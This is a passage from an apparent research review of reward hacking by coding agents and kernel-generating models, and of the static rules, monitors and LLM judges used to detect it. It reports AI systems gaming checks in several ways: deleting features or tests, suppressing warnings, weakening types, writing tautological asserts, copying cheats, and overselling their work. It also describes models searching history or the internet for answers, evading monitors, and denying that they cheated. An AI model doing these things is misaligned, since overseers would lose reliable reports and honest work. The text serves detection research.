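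Liu and colleagues object to the LLM judge in TritonRL because they consider such judges imprecise and prefer to verify code by running it. Their objection is reasonable for things that running the code can establish, such as whether a kernel launched. But they don't measure the judge's errors, and the judge also looks for copying and missing steps in the calculation, which a launch record can't show. Correctness tests may catch a missing step but not a copy of PyTorch's correct answer.

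The two teams' measurements of AutoTriton show how much the definition matters. Liu and colleagues found that 30.6 percent of its attempts on Level 2 were correct, at least as fast as the reference, and free of hacking by their check. Woo and colleagues found that, with a single attempt per Level 2 task, it produced a valid program on only 1 percent of tasks and a program that was both valid and correct on none. The hardware and sampling differed, but most of the gap probably comes from how each team treats a program in which a custom kernel does a small part of the work and PyTorch does the rest.

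None of these studies compares a syntactic rule with an execution check while keeping everything else the same. A clean experiment would start copies of one model from the same examples, then train one with the marker rule, another with the path search and another with the launch record. It would then score all of them with a measure not used in training. Without such an experiment, it is unclear how much of AutoTriton's gaming came from the marker rule. The main evidence against that rule is the programs that satisfied it without using a kernel.

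### Lazy optimization

A program can also run a real kernel, use its result and return the right answer while improving almost nothing. Liu and colleagues call this lazy optimization. In one example, the model wrote a kernel for a simple summation and left everything else to PyTorch. The kernel accounted for 0.014 percent of GPU time. In a better solution to this kind of problem, the model's kernels accounted for 86.15 percent.

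A lenient speed threshold can count lazy optimization as success. During training, the share of programs at least as fast as the reference kept rising, while the share at least 1.2 times as fast levelled off after about 100 steps. AutoTriton's results on Level 2 are similar: 30.6 percent of attempts reached the first threshold and 9.2 percent reached the second. A program that leaves nearly all the work to PyTorch runs at nearly the same speed as PyTorch, so small savings can push it past the first threshold.

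A rule that checks whether a custom kernel exists, or even whether one runs, can't separate these cases. Liu and colleagues therefore changed the reward for a correct program, which had been 1 plus its speedup, capped at 3, by adding the fraction of GPU time spent in the model's own kernels. If both ran at the reference's speed, the summation example would get about 2.00, and a program that spent 86 percent of its time in custom kernels would get about 2.86. They also dropped training examples where this fraction was below 0.3, and kept those between 0.3 and 0.4 with a probability that rose with the fraction.

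This could reward a model for making its own kernel slow, since a slower kernel takes up more of the total time. Liu and colleagues argue that the speedup term prevents this, and simple arithmetic mostly supports them. Let the reference take time 1, the remaining PyTorch operations take time a, and the custom kernel take time t. Below the cap, the speedup plus the kernel's share of the time is:

1/(a + t) + t/(a + t) = (1 + t)/(a + t)

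If a is less than 1, this falls as t grows, so slowing the kernel reduces the reward. If a equals 1, the two effects cancel. The protection is therefore weakest for lazy programs, which leave nearly all of the original work in PyTorch.

The new reward and the filter substantially raised the share of programs with a speedup of at least 1.2 times. A separate correction made training more stable but did not substantially raise that share. The final 8-billion-parameter model reached the threshold in 20.0 percent of Level 2 attempts, up from 5.6 percent before reinforcement learning.

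A stronger baseline also exposes lazy programs. PyTorch includes a compiler that can fuse operations automatically. When Liu and colleagues compiled the reference program, the share of their 14-billion-parameter model's Level 2 attempts that ran at least 1.2 times as fast as the reference fell from 25.6 to 1.9 percent. GPT-5's share fell from 28.6 to 3.6 percent. The compiler could have made many of the apparent improvements by itself.

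Leaving work to PyTorch can be good engineering. The program that spent 86 percent of its time in custom kernels left a convolution to PyTorch. The model had tried to write its own during training, but it couldn't match NVIDIA's highly tuned version. The strict rule in *Kevin* would have given this program zero. That rule would also have blocked the summation example, so it prevents lazy optimization but also rules out some sensible designs.

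### The KernelBench checker and its limits

KernelBench added a static checker in January 2026. *Static Kernel Code Checker* (simonguozirui, 2025), the code change that introduced it, drew partly on the rules from *Kevin*. simonguozirui is the GitHub account of Simon Guo, one of the *Kevin* researchers. The checker searches the text of the code for signs that it calls PyTorch, falls back on PyTorch after an error or inherits the reference's method. It also checks that the code uses the required GPU language. Users can choose whether a pattern leads to rejection or only a warning, and the checker is optional.

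According to the description, the list is incomplete and doesn't replace checks made while the code runs. Guo kept the text patterns because they caught many problems in practice and could quickly scan large collections of existing kernels. A reviewer recommended using syntax trees to find constructions such as `try`. The reviewer also suggested replacing banned PyTorch functions with versions that raise an error, which doesn't depend on recognising every way to write the call. Another of the reviewer's suggestions was to modify the markers themselves to confirm that a kernel runs and takes up most of the time.

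KernelBench's evaluator used to run the reference first, and the submitted kernel's output could then reuse the memory holding the reference's answer. A kernel that computed only part of the answer could pass because the rest was already there. Its code need not look suspicious, since programs routinely reserve memory before filling it. Baronio and colleagues fixed this flaw by running the submission first. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), a study of agents that improve kernels through repeated attempts, instead keeps the reference's memory reserved until the comparison is finished. It also inspects each program's syntax tree before compilation, and a program that fails can never count as the agent's best attempt.

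Other recent systems also keep static rules as one part of a larger verifier. *Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Ascend Triton Kernel Generation* (2026) describes a static check that runs before compilation, correctness tests and timing. Code that fails the check skips those steps, which saves hardware time. The verifier in *MusaCoder* (2026) records cheating and library fallback separately from ordinary errors. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs kernels inside complete AI frameworks, because tests of an isolated kernel can't fully capture how it behaves in use.

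A verifier must also account for how much of the program the model was supposed to replace. The comments in KernelBench's checker distinguish between replacing some operations, which suits people who want the fastest program, and replacing all of them, which may be more useful for training or for testing a model's ability. A reviewer of the checker noted that avoiding PyTorch entirely might be too hard on Level 3 and above. The verifier in *iCoder-27B* makes this distinction part of each task's specification. The code may not delegate an operator to the library if the task is to write that operator, but PyTorch can still handle the rest of a larger program when the task is to replace only one part.

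## What do agents do when a checker reports its findings to them?

A model can also adapt to a checker without any training. In CUA-Gym, for example, a scan returns a matched pattern to the model that wrote the reward script. The model edits the code and the checker runs again, usually until the report is empty or the model runs out of attempts. Its weights don't change, so its response depends on abilities and habits it already has.

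An empty report doesn't show how the finding disappeared. Suppose the shop's website reads an order total from a form, where every entry arrives as text:

```python
def read_total(form: dict[str, str]) -> float:
    return form["total"]
```

A type checker is a static tool that compares the kinds of values a program declares with the kinds it uses. Here it reports that the function declares a number and returns text. An agent can clear this finding in at least four ways:

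- repair the code by returning `float(form["total"])`, which converts the text to a number
- add the comment `# type: ignore`, which suppresses the report for that line
- declare the result as `Any`, a type compatible with everything, so that returning text no longer breaks the declaration
- delete the function and whatever uses it

With the comment or the weaker type, the program still crashes when `delivery_cost` compares the text "60" with the number 50. Deleting the function stops the crash, but then the shop can't read order totals. An agent can respond to a finding about a test in similar ways, by skipping the test, loosening its assertion or deleting it.

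Repeated attempts make an agent more likely to end up hiding a fault, especially when the fault is hard to repair. Suppose that on each attempt an agent has a 5 percent chance of repairing a fault and a 10 percent chance of merely hiding it. Otherwise, the finding remains and the agent tries again. After one attempt, 10 percent of runs have ended with a hidden fault. After five, 37 percent have ended with a hidden fault and 19 percent with a repair. If the chance of repair were 50 percent per attempt, 82 percent of runs would end with a repair within five attempts and 16 percent with a hidden fault. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but a real agent may learn from the failed ones.

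### Deleting the feature to remove the defect

*Fixed or Deleted?* measures how often agents choose deletion. Its author, Laura Wynter, is affiliated with the company that develops CodeAssure, the commercial checker it evaluates. To limit bias, Wynter fixed the defects and scoring criteria before any agent ran and kept the checker out of the scoring. But the same team built the scorer and the checker, and nobody has done a blinded audit of the final code.

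The experiment used 25 pull requests (proposed code changes) to ten open-source projects. Each pull request added a small feature, and together they contained 31 planted defects. A typical defect was a data module that imported code from the web layer, which the project's rules forbade. Three Claude models, from smallest to largest Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1, attempted every pull request five times in each configuration, for 125 runs per model and configuration.

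An agent working without the checker was told to review the change and fix any problems the change introduced. An agent with the checker was told to fix its findings, each of which gave the location of a violation and a goal for the repair, but no patch. If findings remained after the first session, the agent got a second one. No agent could compile code or run tests.

The scorer counted a run as a removal if the planted defects were gone but a non-test file that the pull request had added was missing or empty. It also counted reverting a rename as a removal when the rename was the feature. After the runs, Wynter built the code wherever possible and inspected each apparent repair for features removed in some other way. The repair rates below include only runs that also passed this check.

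| Model | Removals, alone | Removals, findings only | Removals, findings and deletion check | Repaired, alone | Repaired, findings only | Repaired, findings and deletion check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 19 | 7 | 26% | 54% | 69% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 31 | 29 | 2 | 46% | 70% | 90% |
| Fable 5.1 | 44 | 17 | 0 | 45% | 85% | 93% |

Working alone, Fable removed the feature in more than a third of its runs. When a defect is in a new file, deleting the file is the quickest way to satisfy an instruction to fix whatever the change got wrong. Fable would have scored 80 percent and Sonnet 72 percent if the score had counted only whether the defect was gone, although the two repaired about the same number of defects. Wynter suggests that a more capable agent may be more willing to take large actions, but did not test this.

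Reporting the findings raised the repair rate for every model but had no consistent effect on removals. Fable removed fewer features than it did without them, Haiku removed more, and Sonnet removed about as many. Wynter then compared these runs with others in which CodeAssure also reported the disappearance of any file the pull request had added. With this extra rule, removals across the three models fell from 65 to 9 out of 375 runs. The share of runs in which the defect was gone, whether by repair or removal, changed little, so the rule mostly replaced removals with attempts at repair.

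The rule raised the rate of working repairs by 15 percentage points for Haiku and 21 for Sonnet, both statistically significant gains. Fable's 8-point gain was not significant, partly because nine of its rewrites in one project didn't compile. The rule also raised the cost per change by 13 to 42 percent, since more runs needed a second session.

### Why the extra rule worked

In several of the training experiments, forbidding one trick left the model free to learn another. Adding a rule worked much better here, probably because the deletion check, like the file comparison in Countdown-Code, tests the outcome. It doesn't matter how the agent deleted a file.

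All three models could also usually make an honest repair once a finding gave them the location and the goal. The pressure on the agents was slight, because each had at most two sessions and no training step made its successful tricks more common. Wynter didn't test these explanations separately.

The later inspection suggests that agents rarely, if ever, switched from deleting files to removing features in ways the scorer missed. It rejected 29 apparent repairs from the runs without the deletion check and 35 from the runs with it, a small increase compared with the 56 removals that the check prevented. Many of the rejected repairs didn't compile.

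Still, the rule has a gap that a more persistent agent could use. In 21 Python repairs across the whole study, the agent kept the file but deleted a validator, which is code that checks incoming data. The validator depended on an import that the project's layering rule forbade, so deleting it cleared the finding. Eight of these cases occurred with the deletion check switched on, because the check detects missing files but not missing behaviour in the files that remain. Wynter recommends extending it to functions and validators.

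Findings can also mislead an agent that isn't trying to game them. One pull request made a function's parameter required but left four existing calls without it. CodeAssure reported only one of the four. In four of its five runs, Haiku fixed that call and stopped, and the checker then reported nothing more. Without the checker, Haiku had fixed the whole problem every time. Sonnet and Fable avoided this mistake by giving the parameter a default value, which made all four calls valid again. After the study, the company changed the checker to report all four calls.

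The content of the feedback also matters. When Haiku and Sonnet received comments from GitHub Copilot's general code review instead, their repair rates were 32 and 46 percent, not significantly different from their rates when working alone. However, Copilot had not been given the projects' rules in custom instructions, and the agents that received its comments had only one session.

An empty report can also prevent unnecessary edits. On five additional pull requests with no defect, agents working without the checker edited the code in 64 to 100 percent of runs, and Fable sometimes deleted the feature. When the checker reported nothing, no agent changed any code. This difference is partly due to the instructions, since an agent told to fix findings has nothing to do when there are none.

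### Suppression comments and honest disagreement

Human programmers routinely suppress warnings. *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counted 7,357 suppression comments in 46 open-source Python projects that use the linter Pylint. That is about one for every six files, though 14 projects had none and one had 3,200.

Many of these comments do nothing. In ten projects that the researchers studied closely, 50.8 percent of 1,873 suppressions no longer affected any warning. Sometimes a programmer had fixed the problem but left the comment. In other cases, Pylint had renamed the warning and the comment still used the old name. The number of suppression comments is therefore a poor measure of how many problems they hide.

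Hu and colleagues also investigated why programmers suppressed warnings, combining the Python projects with Java and JavaScript projects by students. False alarms accounted for 34.4 percent of cases. In another 26.8 percent, the programmer accepted the warning as correct but chose not to act on it. In 21.1 percent, all from the students' JavaScript, the tool was badly configured. In the Python projects alone, programmers chose not to act on a correct warning in about 49 percent of cases, mostly to keep a coding convention that Pylint flagged, and about 31 percent were false alarms.

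An agent can have good reasons to suppress a warning. *CodeCureAgent* (Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) gives an example in which a static analyser warns that a class never uses one of its private fields. The analyser's documentation recommends deleting the field. But a third-party library generates code that uses it, so the warning is wrong and deleting the field would break the program.

Their system makes an agent investigate each warning before anything changes. The agent can search the code and read the rule's documentation, and it must give a verdict and explain it. A second agent then repairs the code if the warning is correct and suppresses the warning if it isn't. On 1,000 warnings from 106 Java projects, the system judged 30.4 percent to be false alarms. The researchers checked 291 of its classifications by hand and found 91.8 percent correct.

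Afterwards, the system builds the project, runs the analyser again and runs the tests. These steps can reject a bad repair, but they do little to catch a bad suppression. A suppression comment doesn't change what the program does, so the project will normally build and pass its tests whether or not the warning was correct, and the system has to rely on its earlier investigation to prevent bad suppressions.

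Suppressing a warning is gaming when the agent does it to get the empty report that counts as success, and either has reason to believe the warning is correct or hasn't checked. An honest suppression can leave an identical comment in the code. A static rule can require a written reason beside every new suppression, which gives a reviewer something to check, but it can't establish that the reason is true.

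If a checker requires a reason for each suppressed warning, an agent can write a meaningless one, just as unused kernels satisfied the Triton marker rule. *ADK Arena* (2026) has language models write agents using a specified software framework, and some of the resulting programs mentioned the framework without using it. *ADK Arena*'s static check rejects these programs, and also those that bypass the framework and call a model directly. A made-up reason for a suppression would be harder to reject, because recognising it requires understanding the warning.

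Broad suppressions can also hide later violations. Hu and colleagues found 59 cases in which an existing suppression may have unintentionally hidden later warnings, at least 184 warnings in all. Of these suppressions, 34 applied to a whole file and only 4 to a single line. One comment at the top of a file initially covered three warnings and later 56 more. If an agent suppresses a rule for a whole file, the checker won't report later violations of that rule in the file, even if the agent makes no further attempt at evasion. Limiting each suppression to one line and one rule avoids most of this.

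### Weaker types and weaker checks

Weakened types are easier to count than dishonest suppressions. *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Hassan and Hindle, 2026) studied TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with type checking. Its `any` type, like Python's `Any`, turns off most checking for a value. In pull requests that involved types, agents added `any` an average of 2.16 times, and people added it 0.24 times. Agents also more often used constructs that make the checker accept something it can't verify, such as that a value is never missing.

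The comparison covers 545 pull requests by agents and 269 by people, selected from about 38,700 in two rounds of filtering. The averages are per pull request, so larger changes would raise them even if the code were no weaker. Agents also used more than twice as many different advanced type features per pull request, including sound ones. The gap in uses of `any` was small relative to the variation between pull requests, with a standardised difference of 0.32. GitHub Copilot's coding agent removed more uses of `any` than it added.

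Lee and colleagues conclude that agents put successful compilation ahead of type safety. Their counts are compatible with that, but they don't connect the weak types to earlier checker findings. An agent may write `any` in its first draft because it doesn't know the right type, which is poor engineering but not an attempt to clear a finding.

Agents can also weaken the checks. GitHub's guide for human reviewers, *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them*, warns that when a check fails, agents sometimes remove tests, skip the linter or alter a test command so that failure counts as success. It advises reviewers to demand an explicit justification if a change alters the required test coverage, makes a check run less often, or removes, renames or skips tests.

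The guide gives no figures for how often this happens. A static rule can easily find many of these changes because test and linter settings are usually in a few known files. But teams also have good reasons to rename tests or change settings, so a rule can flag the changes that need a justification, and a person can judge whether the justification is good.

### What happens in ordinary use

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study by the research organisation Transluce, examined about 8,600 real sessions, some from a public collection called SWE-chat and some from Transluce's own use of coding agents. A language model checked each transcript for overselling and monitor evasion. Overselling meant giving the user a better impression of the work than the evidence in the session supported. Monitor evasion meant weakening a check or review process without the user's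 permission.

| Behaviour | SWE-chat, all cases | SWE-chat, severe | Transluce, all cases | Transluce, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

In one severe case of overselling, a user asked an agent to update a set of integration tests, which check that parts of a program work together. The agent deleted a test that was still failing and announced that the conversion was complete. It mentioned the deletion in its private reasoning but not in the announcement. In another session, an agent inserted comments that turned off type checking throughout the test files in two directories, reasoning that this was quicker than fixing the errors.

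The overall rates include much milder cases. For example, one agent counted as overselling because it listed a navigation link as verified when it had deployed the code but couldn't see the page. The severe verdicts deserve somewhat more confidence than the broader ones, because a second model reviewed them sceptically while the researchers were refining the criteria. However, one user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of monitor evasion, possibly because that user's projects had unusually explicit review rules.

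These are rates per session, and many sessions had no check to weaken, so they don't measure how often an agent games a finding when it receives one. The difference between the two sources is also hard to interpret because their users, tasks and models differed.

An empty checker report is more misleading when the agent oversells its work, because a user who also sees a confident summary has no reason to suspect that a test is missing. A list of deleted tests and files, generated from the code change itself, would have exposed the deleted integration test without relying on the agent's account.

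### Does a rejection deter other agents?

Agents in a team often share a record of their work, so a checker's verdict on one agent's code may reach the others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents would avoid a cheat after seeing a reviewer reject it. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty visible test, which every correct solution failed, so an agent could pass it only by cheating. Their instructions forbade special-casing the test's inputs or tampering with the tests, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

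In one experiment, a language model reviewed a cheat submitted by one agent, and another agent then saw the code and the verdict. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them (34 percent) went on to cheat. In a separate experiment, the same model cheated 7 percent of the time when working alone. The experiments differed in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing a rejected cheat.

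Agents copied a cheat less often when the record said it had been rejected than when it said the cheat had been accepted. In an experiment that varied only the record, 96 percent of agents copied a cheat marked as accepted. The rate fell to 68 percent when one added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. Agents may treat an acceptance as permission, and the record also shows them a method that works. A rejection doesn't remove the method, because an agent could still see from the rejected code how to pass a test that no honest solution would pass.

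Knowing the acceptance criterion may be enough to make agents start cheating. Of 68 agents that worked alone and read that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 cheated, though none had seen another agent do it. Of 68 team agents that had an empty record and did not read this statement, 4 cheated.

A specific warning worked better than a bare label in some conditions. When the record showed a cheat with no verdict, 54 of 84 agents cheated. After an honest teammate identified the faulty test and repeated the rule in the team chat, 18 of 84 did. In another experiment, the warning came after the cheat had been accepted, and 82 percent still cheated. Vaid suggests running hidden tests before marking anything as accepted, and proposes studying whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record would stop them from spreading.

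These agents were reacting to a verdict on someone else's work, so the 34 percent does not measure how often agents cheat again after a reviewer rejects their own code. They also faced a harder choice than the agents in *Fixed or Deleted?*, who could satisfy the checker by repairing the code. In Vaid's experiments, the only honest options were to fail the test or report that it was faulty. Most of the evidence comes from one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it saw an accepted cheat.

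## How much gaming do rules catch, and at what cost in false alarms?

A detector's recall is the share of all gaming that it flags, and its precision is the share of its flags that are gaming. A rule that flags every submission has perfect recall but very low precision. A rule against `or True` might have excellent precision and still catch almost no gaming. Few of the studies described so far report either figure, and the 94 percent that Hora and Robbes found is a precision for detecting mocks, not gaming.

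### Seventeen false alarms for each hack

In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured the precision of rules aimed at gaming itself. They tested FrogNano, a small coding agent built at Microsoft Research, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks based on real issues in Python projects. The agent had network access and unrestricted use of the command line. The rules flagged 546 of 2,499 runs for suspicious signs, such as reading the project's version history, downloading anything from a code-hosting site or editing a test file. A majority vote of three language models confirmed 31 of the flagged runs as hacks, a precision of 5.7 percent.

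Those counts come from the paper's appendix. According to the main text, the rules flagged 21.3 percent of runs and the judges confirmed 2.5 percent. If the 2.5 percent is a share of all runs, precision was still low, at about 12 percent.

The rules' recall is unknown. The judges reviewed only the runs the rules selected, so a hack that matched no rule wasn't counted. Their instructions also warned that most candidates were false alarms and told them not to guess, so they may have rejected some real hacks.

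Kim and colleagues made the rules broad on purpose. Low precision does little harm in a first filter because flagging a run only means that a judge reads it, and the judges had to read 546 runs instead of 2,499. Narrower rules would reduce the reading further but would probably miss more hacks, which no later step would recover.

The same rules would work very badly as a training penalty, a use that Kim and colleagues did not try. About 17 honest runs would lose reward for every hack penalised. If all the unflagged runs were honest, 21 percent of honest runs would be penalised.

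These false alarms fall on particular habits, whereas random ones would mostly slow training down. Suppose two attempts fix a bug, and one also adds a test to an existing test file to catch the bug if it returns. If a rule penalises edits to test files, the more careful attempt scores lower, and training teaches the model to stop writing tests. False alarms mattered less in kernel training because a model could write good kernels without `try` or `pass`, but an agent that avoided everything on FrogNano's list would be a worse engineer. Leaving flagged runs out of training would be milder than penalising them, but it would still remove many examples of careful debugging.

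### Why honest work matches the rules

Commands that read version history were the most common source of false alarms. Programmers often use them to read old commits and find out when a bug appeared. The same commands can reveal later commits, including the published fix, if the agent's copy of the repository still contains them. A rule that matches only the command can't distinguish these cases. Checking the commit's date usually separates them, because anything older than the task's starting point is legitimate to read.

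Other shortcuts for telling them apart can fail, such as assuming that a higher issue number means a later change. The benchmark's task numbers for the Django web framework are pull request numbers, but commit messages cite ticket numbers from a separate system, so a ticket can have a higher number than the task and still be years older.

Edits to tests are just as hard to classify by pattern. In one task from the mathematics library SymPy, the correct fix made a function return a value where it used to raise an error, so an agent that rewrote the old test to expect the value was making a legitimate edit. In tasks from the documentation tool Sphinx, about 200 of 220 submitted changes contained identical edits to configuration files, including test settings. These edits came from the prepared test environment, not the agents.

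The judges' instructions also include a real tautological assertion that an agent wrote for the library scikit-learn:

```python
assert np.logical_or(thresholds <= 1, thresholds >= 0).all()
```

Every real number is either at most 1 or at least 0, so the assertion passes for any ordinary values. The agent presumably meant "and". This is the same fault as `cost == 0 or cost != 0`, and simple rules would miss it too. Kim and colleagues record such tests as a problem with the agent's reporting, not as a hack, because they may be honest mistakes. By that definition, flagging this assertion would be a false alarm, although most teams would want to know about it.

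### Three detectors on the same submissions

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, compared test-file edit detection, held-out tests and LLM judges with human review. They gave agents 154 hard programming-contest problems. The agent worked in a folder containing the problem description, a solution file to fill in, some test cases and a script that ran them, all of which it could edit. The main comparison used Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro, all models from 2025.

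Human reviewers classified 14 of the three agents' submissions as reward hacks. In 13, the agent hard-coded answers to test cases, and in one it modified the test script. Nine of the 14 were on a group of nine problems whose tests were wrong or rejected some correct answers, which made honest success difficult or impossible.

Edit detection flags any change to the test cases or the test script. It caught the modified script but none of the 13 hard-coded solutions. It also flagged five or six runs (the paper gives both numbers) in which Gemini deleted the script after passing the tests with a correct solution. Gabor and colleagues attribute the deletions to training that taught the model to clean up its own test files. The submission with the modified script was also correct, so edit detection identified every file change correctly without exposing a wrong solution.

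Like the file comparison in Countdown-Code, this method detects tampering exactly. But hard-coded answers go into the solution file, which the agent is supposed to change. A rule for that file has to be based on what the code contains, and may raise false alarms, as TestJack's does.

Each problem had up to ten held-out tests that the agent never saw. The method flagged a submission if it passed all the visible tests but failed a held-out one. It flagged 14 submissions, of which seven were hacks, three were heuristic solutions, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed a special case. Heuristic solutions work for many inputs without solving the general problem, for instance by returning the same answer for every large input. If only the hacks count as correct flags, the method had a precision of 50 percent. It caught seven of the 14 known hacks. Of the seven it missed, four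 passed every test and three failed at least one visible test.

The LLM judge, GPT-5, did best. On 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code, it missed two hacks and raised three false alarms. Four of these five errors were on the nine problems with faulty tests. But people reviewed only the submissions that at least one method had flagged, plus some spot checks. A hack that got past every method would probably not be counted, so each method's true recall could be lower.

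Contest solutions are also short enough for a judge to read in full. Gabor and colleagues cite a test in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran GPT-5 on more complex tasks. The model hacked in 18 of 789 runs. A judge in that test missed 16.7 percent of hacks and wrongly flagged 4.6 percent of honest runs. If those rates held across all 789 runs, the judge would flag 15 hacks and about 35 honest runs. Its precision would be 30 percent, even with fairly low error rates, because honest runs far outnumber hacks.

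### Judges on harder tasks

*ImpossibleBench*, a 2025 benchmark, needs no human labels. It alters the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the task descriptions. As with the faulty tests in Vaid's experiments, an honest solution can't pass, so every pass is a cheat. *ImpossibleBench* then used two 2025 models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, to judge the transcripts.

On contest problems, the judges caught 86 to 89 percent of cheats. On SWE-bench tasks, where an agent works in a whole repository, Sonnet 4 caught 42 to 50 percent and Opus 4 caught 57 to 65 percent. The false-alarm rate is uncertain. The judges flagged some runs on tasks with unaltered tests, but when the researchers read a sample of those runs, most were real cheating.

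In one cheat that the judge missed, the agent's task was to stop Django from using the old names of two database settings. The agent first wrote a correct fix that preferred the new names. When the altered test failed, it reversed the order so that the old name took priority, and explained this as backward compatibility. The judge accepted the explanation. A static rule would have missed the cheat too, because code that tries two setting names in turn is ordinary.

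*ImpossibleBench* also allows a rough estimate of how many cheats edit detection would catch on the harder tasks. A language model sorted the successful cheats into four methods, one of which was modifying tests. In the version where the tests contradicted each other, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder modified tests in more than 79 percent of their cheats. GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods more than 14 percent of the time, so modified tests can account for at most 58 percent of theirs. A rule against editing tests would therefore catch most cheats by the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder but possibly fewer than half of those by GPT-5 or o3, so recall measured on one model may be a poor guide to recall on another.

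In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested six newer judges, all language models available in January 2026. Their benchmark, TRACE, contains 517 transcripts, of which 249 are benign and the rest contain hacks from 54 categories. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the transcripts, with instructions to make the hacks subtle, and three software engineers checked them.

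The best of them, GPT-5.2, scored 45 percent when it judged one transcript at a time and 63 percent when it could compare several. These are F1 scores, which combine precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), averaged over the hacked and benign transcripts, so they should not be read as the share of hacks caught. On an evenly split set, flipping a coin would score about 50 percent.

A combined score also doesn't show which kind of error a detector makes. Claude Opus 4.5 had perfect precision but very low recall. FrogNano's rules had such low precision that their F1 score for hacks would have been 0.11 even if they had caught every hack. Claude Opus 4.5 would be a safer basis for a penalty, while FrogNano's rules would be a better first filter.

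TRACE also compares syntactic hacks, such as modifying tests or targeting specific test cases, with semantic ones, such as misusing tools or exploiting leaked information. Deshpande and colleagues scored how well a model identified the type of hack in transcripts it had correctly flagged. The scores were roughly 0.6 to 0.95 for syntactic categories and 0.0 to 0.4 for semantic ones. They don't measure how often the model detected a hack.

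All the detectors in TRACE are language models, so this gap doesn't measure how well fixed rules perform. Rules would probably also do better on syntactic hacks, because those leave more regular traces in the code, but TRACE didn't test this.

### Gaming that leaves no trace in the code

Sometimes the submitted code is correct because the agent copied it. Benchmark tasks often come from bugs that open-source developers have already fixed, and an agent with network access can look up the published fix. FrogNano's appendix includes a run on a Django task that Kim and colleagues count as a confirmed hack. The rules flagged an attempt to fetch the published fix, and the submitted code matches that fix except for the wording of a comment. A scan of the final code would find only the repair that Django's developers had approved, and held-out tests wouldn't reveal the copying either, since the code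 is correct.

The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) measures how often this happens in the training of one of the team's own models. An automated reviewer examined the commands, file accesses and edits in each run. The table shows some of the behaviours it found and how often runs with each one passed the hidden tests.

| Behaviour | Share of runs (%) | Runs that passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
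| All runs | 100 | 60.0 |
| Retrieving the published solution | 4.3 | 72.3 |
| Looking up an outside fix | 7.0 | 61.7 |
| Searching the repository's history | 21.1 | 56.6 |
| Overfitting to visible tests | 30.0 | 51.6 |
| Tampering with evaluation scripts | 8.3 | 41.5 |

Retrieving the solution was relatively rare but was most strongly linked to success. The team had already removed later commits from the repositories and cut off network access where a task didn't need it, which may explain why searching the history no longer helped. The table doesn't prove that retrieval caused the higher pass rate. If agents look for answers mainly when a task is hard, the real advantage of retrieval may be larger than 12 points.

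The team then trained a model with a monitor that checked the log of each run against a list of suspicious patterns and penalised matches. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of runs that passed and triggered the monitor was 28.57 percent without this training and 0.56 percent with it. The share that passed without triggering it rose by half, from 40.22 to 60.53 percent. The total pass rate fell from about 69 to 61 percent.

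These results suggest that pattern rules can be useful when they have the right evidence, in this case a log of actions rather than the final code. But the same monitor supplied both the penalty and the final count, so a model that had learned to look up answers in a way the monitor didn't detect would also appear clean.

An unsuccessful search for the answer leaves even less evidence. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave models 20 difficult tasks from Linux, the video tool FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM, and ran each model three times per task. The environment was read-only and had no network access, and Gui had removed all later commits from the repositories, so there were no answers to find. Nearly every model still searched for them.

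The models usually tried to solve the problem honestly first. When they got stuck, they searched other branches for later commits, then Git's internal storage for deleted ones, and finally the rest of the disk for a newer copy of the source or the hidden tests. Gui found these attempts only by reading the logs. They were rare on easy problems, so a benchmark made of easy tasks could make it seem that a model never cheats.

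Some of the actions Gui counts may be legitimate. The most serious category includes listing installed packages and system header files. One task was to repair missing header includes and another was to fix the linking of an installed library, and an engineer might well run those commands for either.

Researchers also disagree about which look-ups are cheating. *Shortcutting the Fix* (2026), which classifies such behaviour in coding benchmarks, counts the use of `git log --all` (which lists commits on every branch) as cheating, but Gui considers it routine. *Shortcutting the Fix* also counts code that an agent writes from its claimed memory of the published fix, which Gui considers honest because the model had that knowledge from the start. A rule that flags `git log --all` would be correct by one definition and raise a false alarm by the other, so a precision figure means little unless the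 reader knows which definition was used.

### How often the newest models cheat

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on five models it had tested on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated at least once, and most would not admit it when asked, according to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. A Chinese account of the same tests, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), gives rates ranging from 7.8 percent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, which attempted to cheat in 67 of 475 runs.

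Models typically gamed a task by searching the internet for solutions or attacking systems outside that task. The answer to each task was a short string hidden in the target system, so a detector could not tell from the submission how the model had obtained it. Reading the models' written reasoning did not reveal every case.

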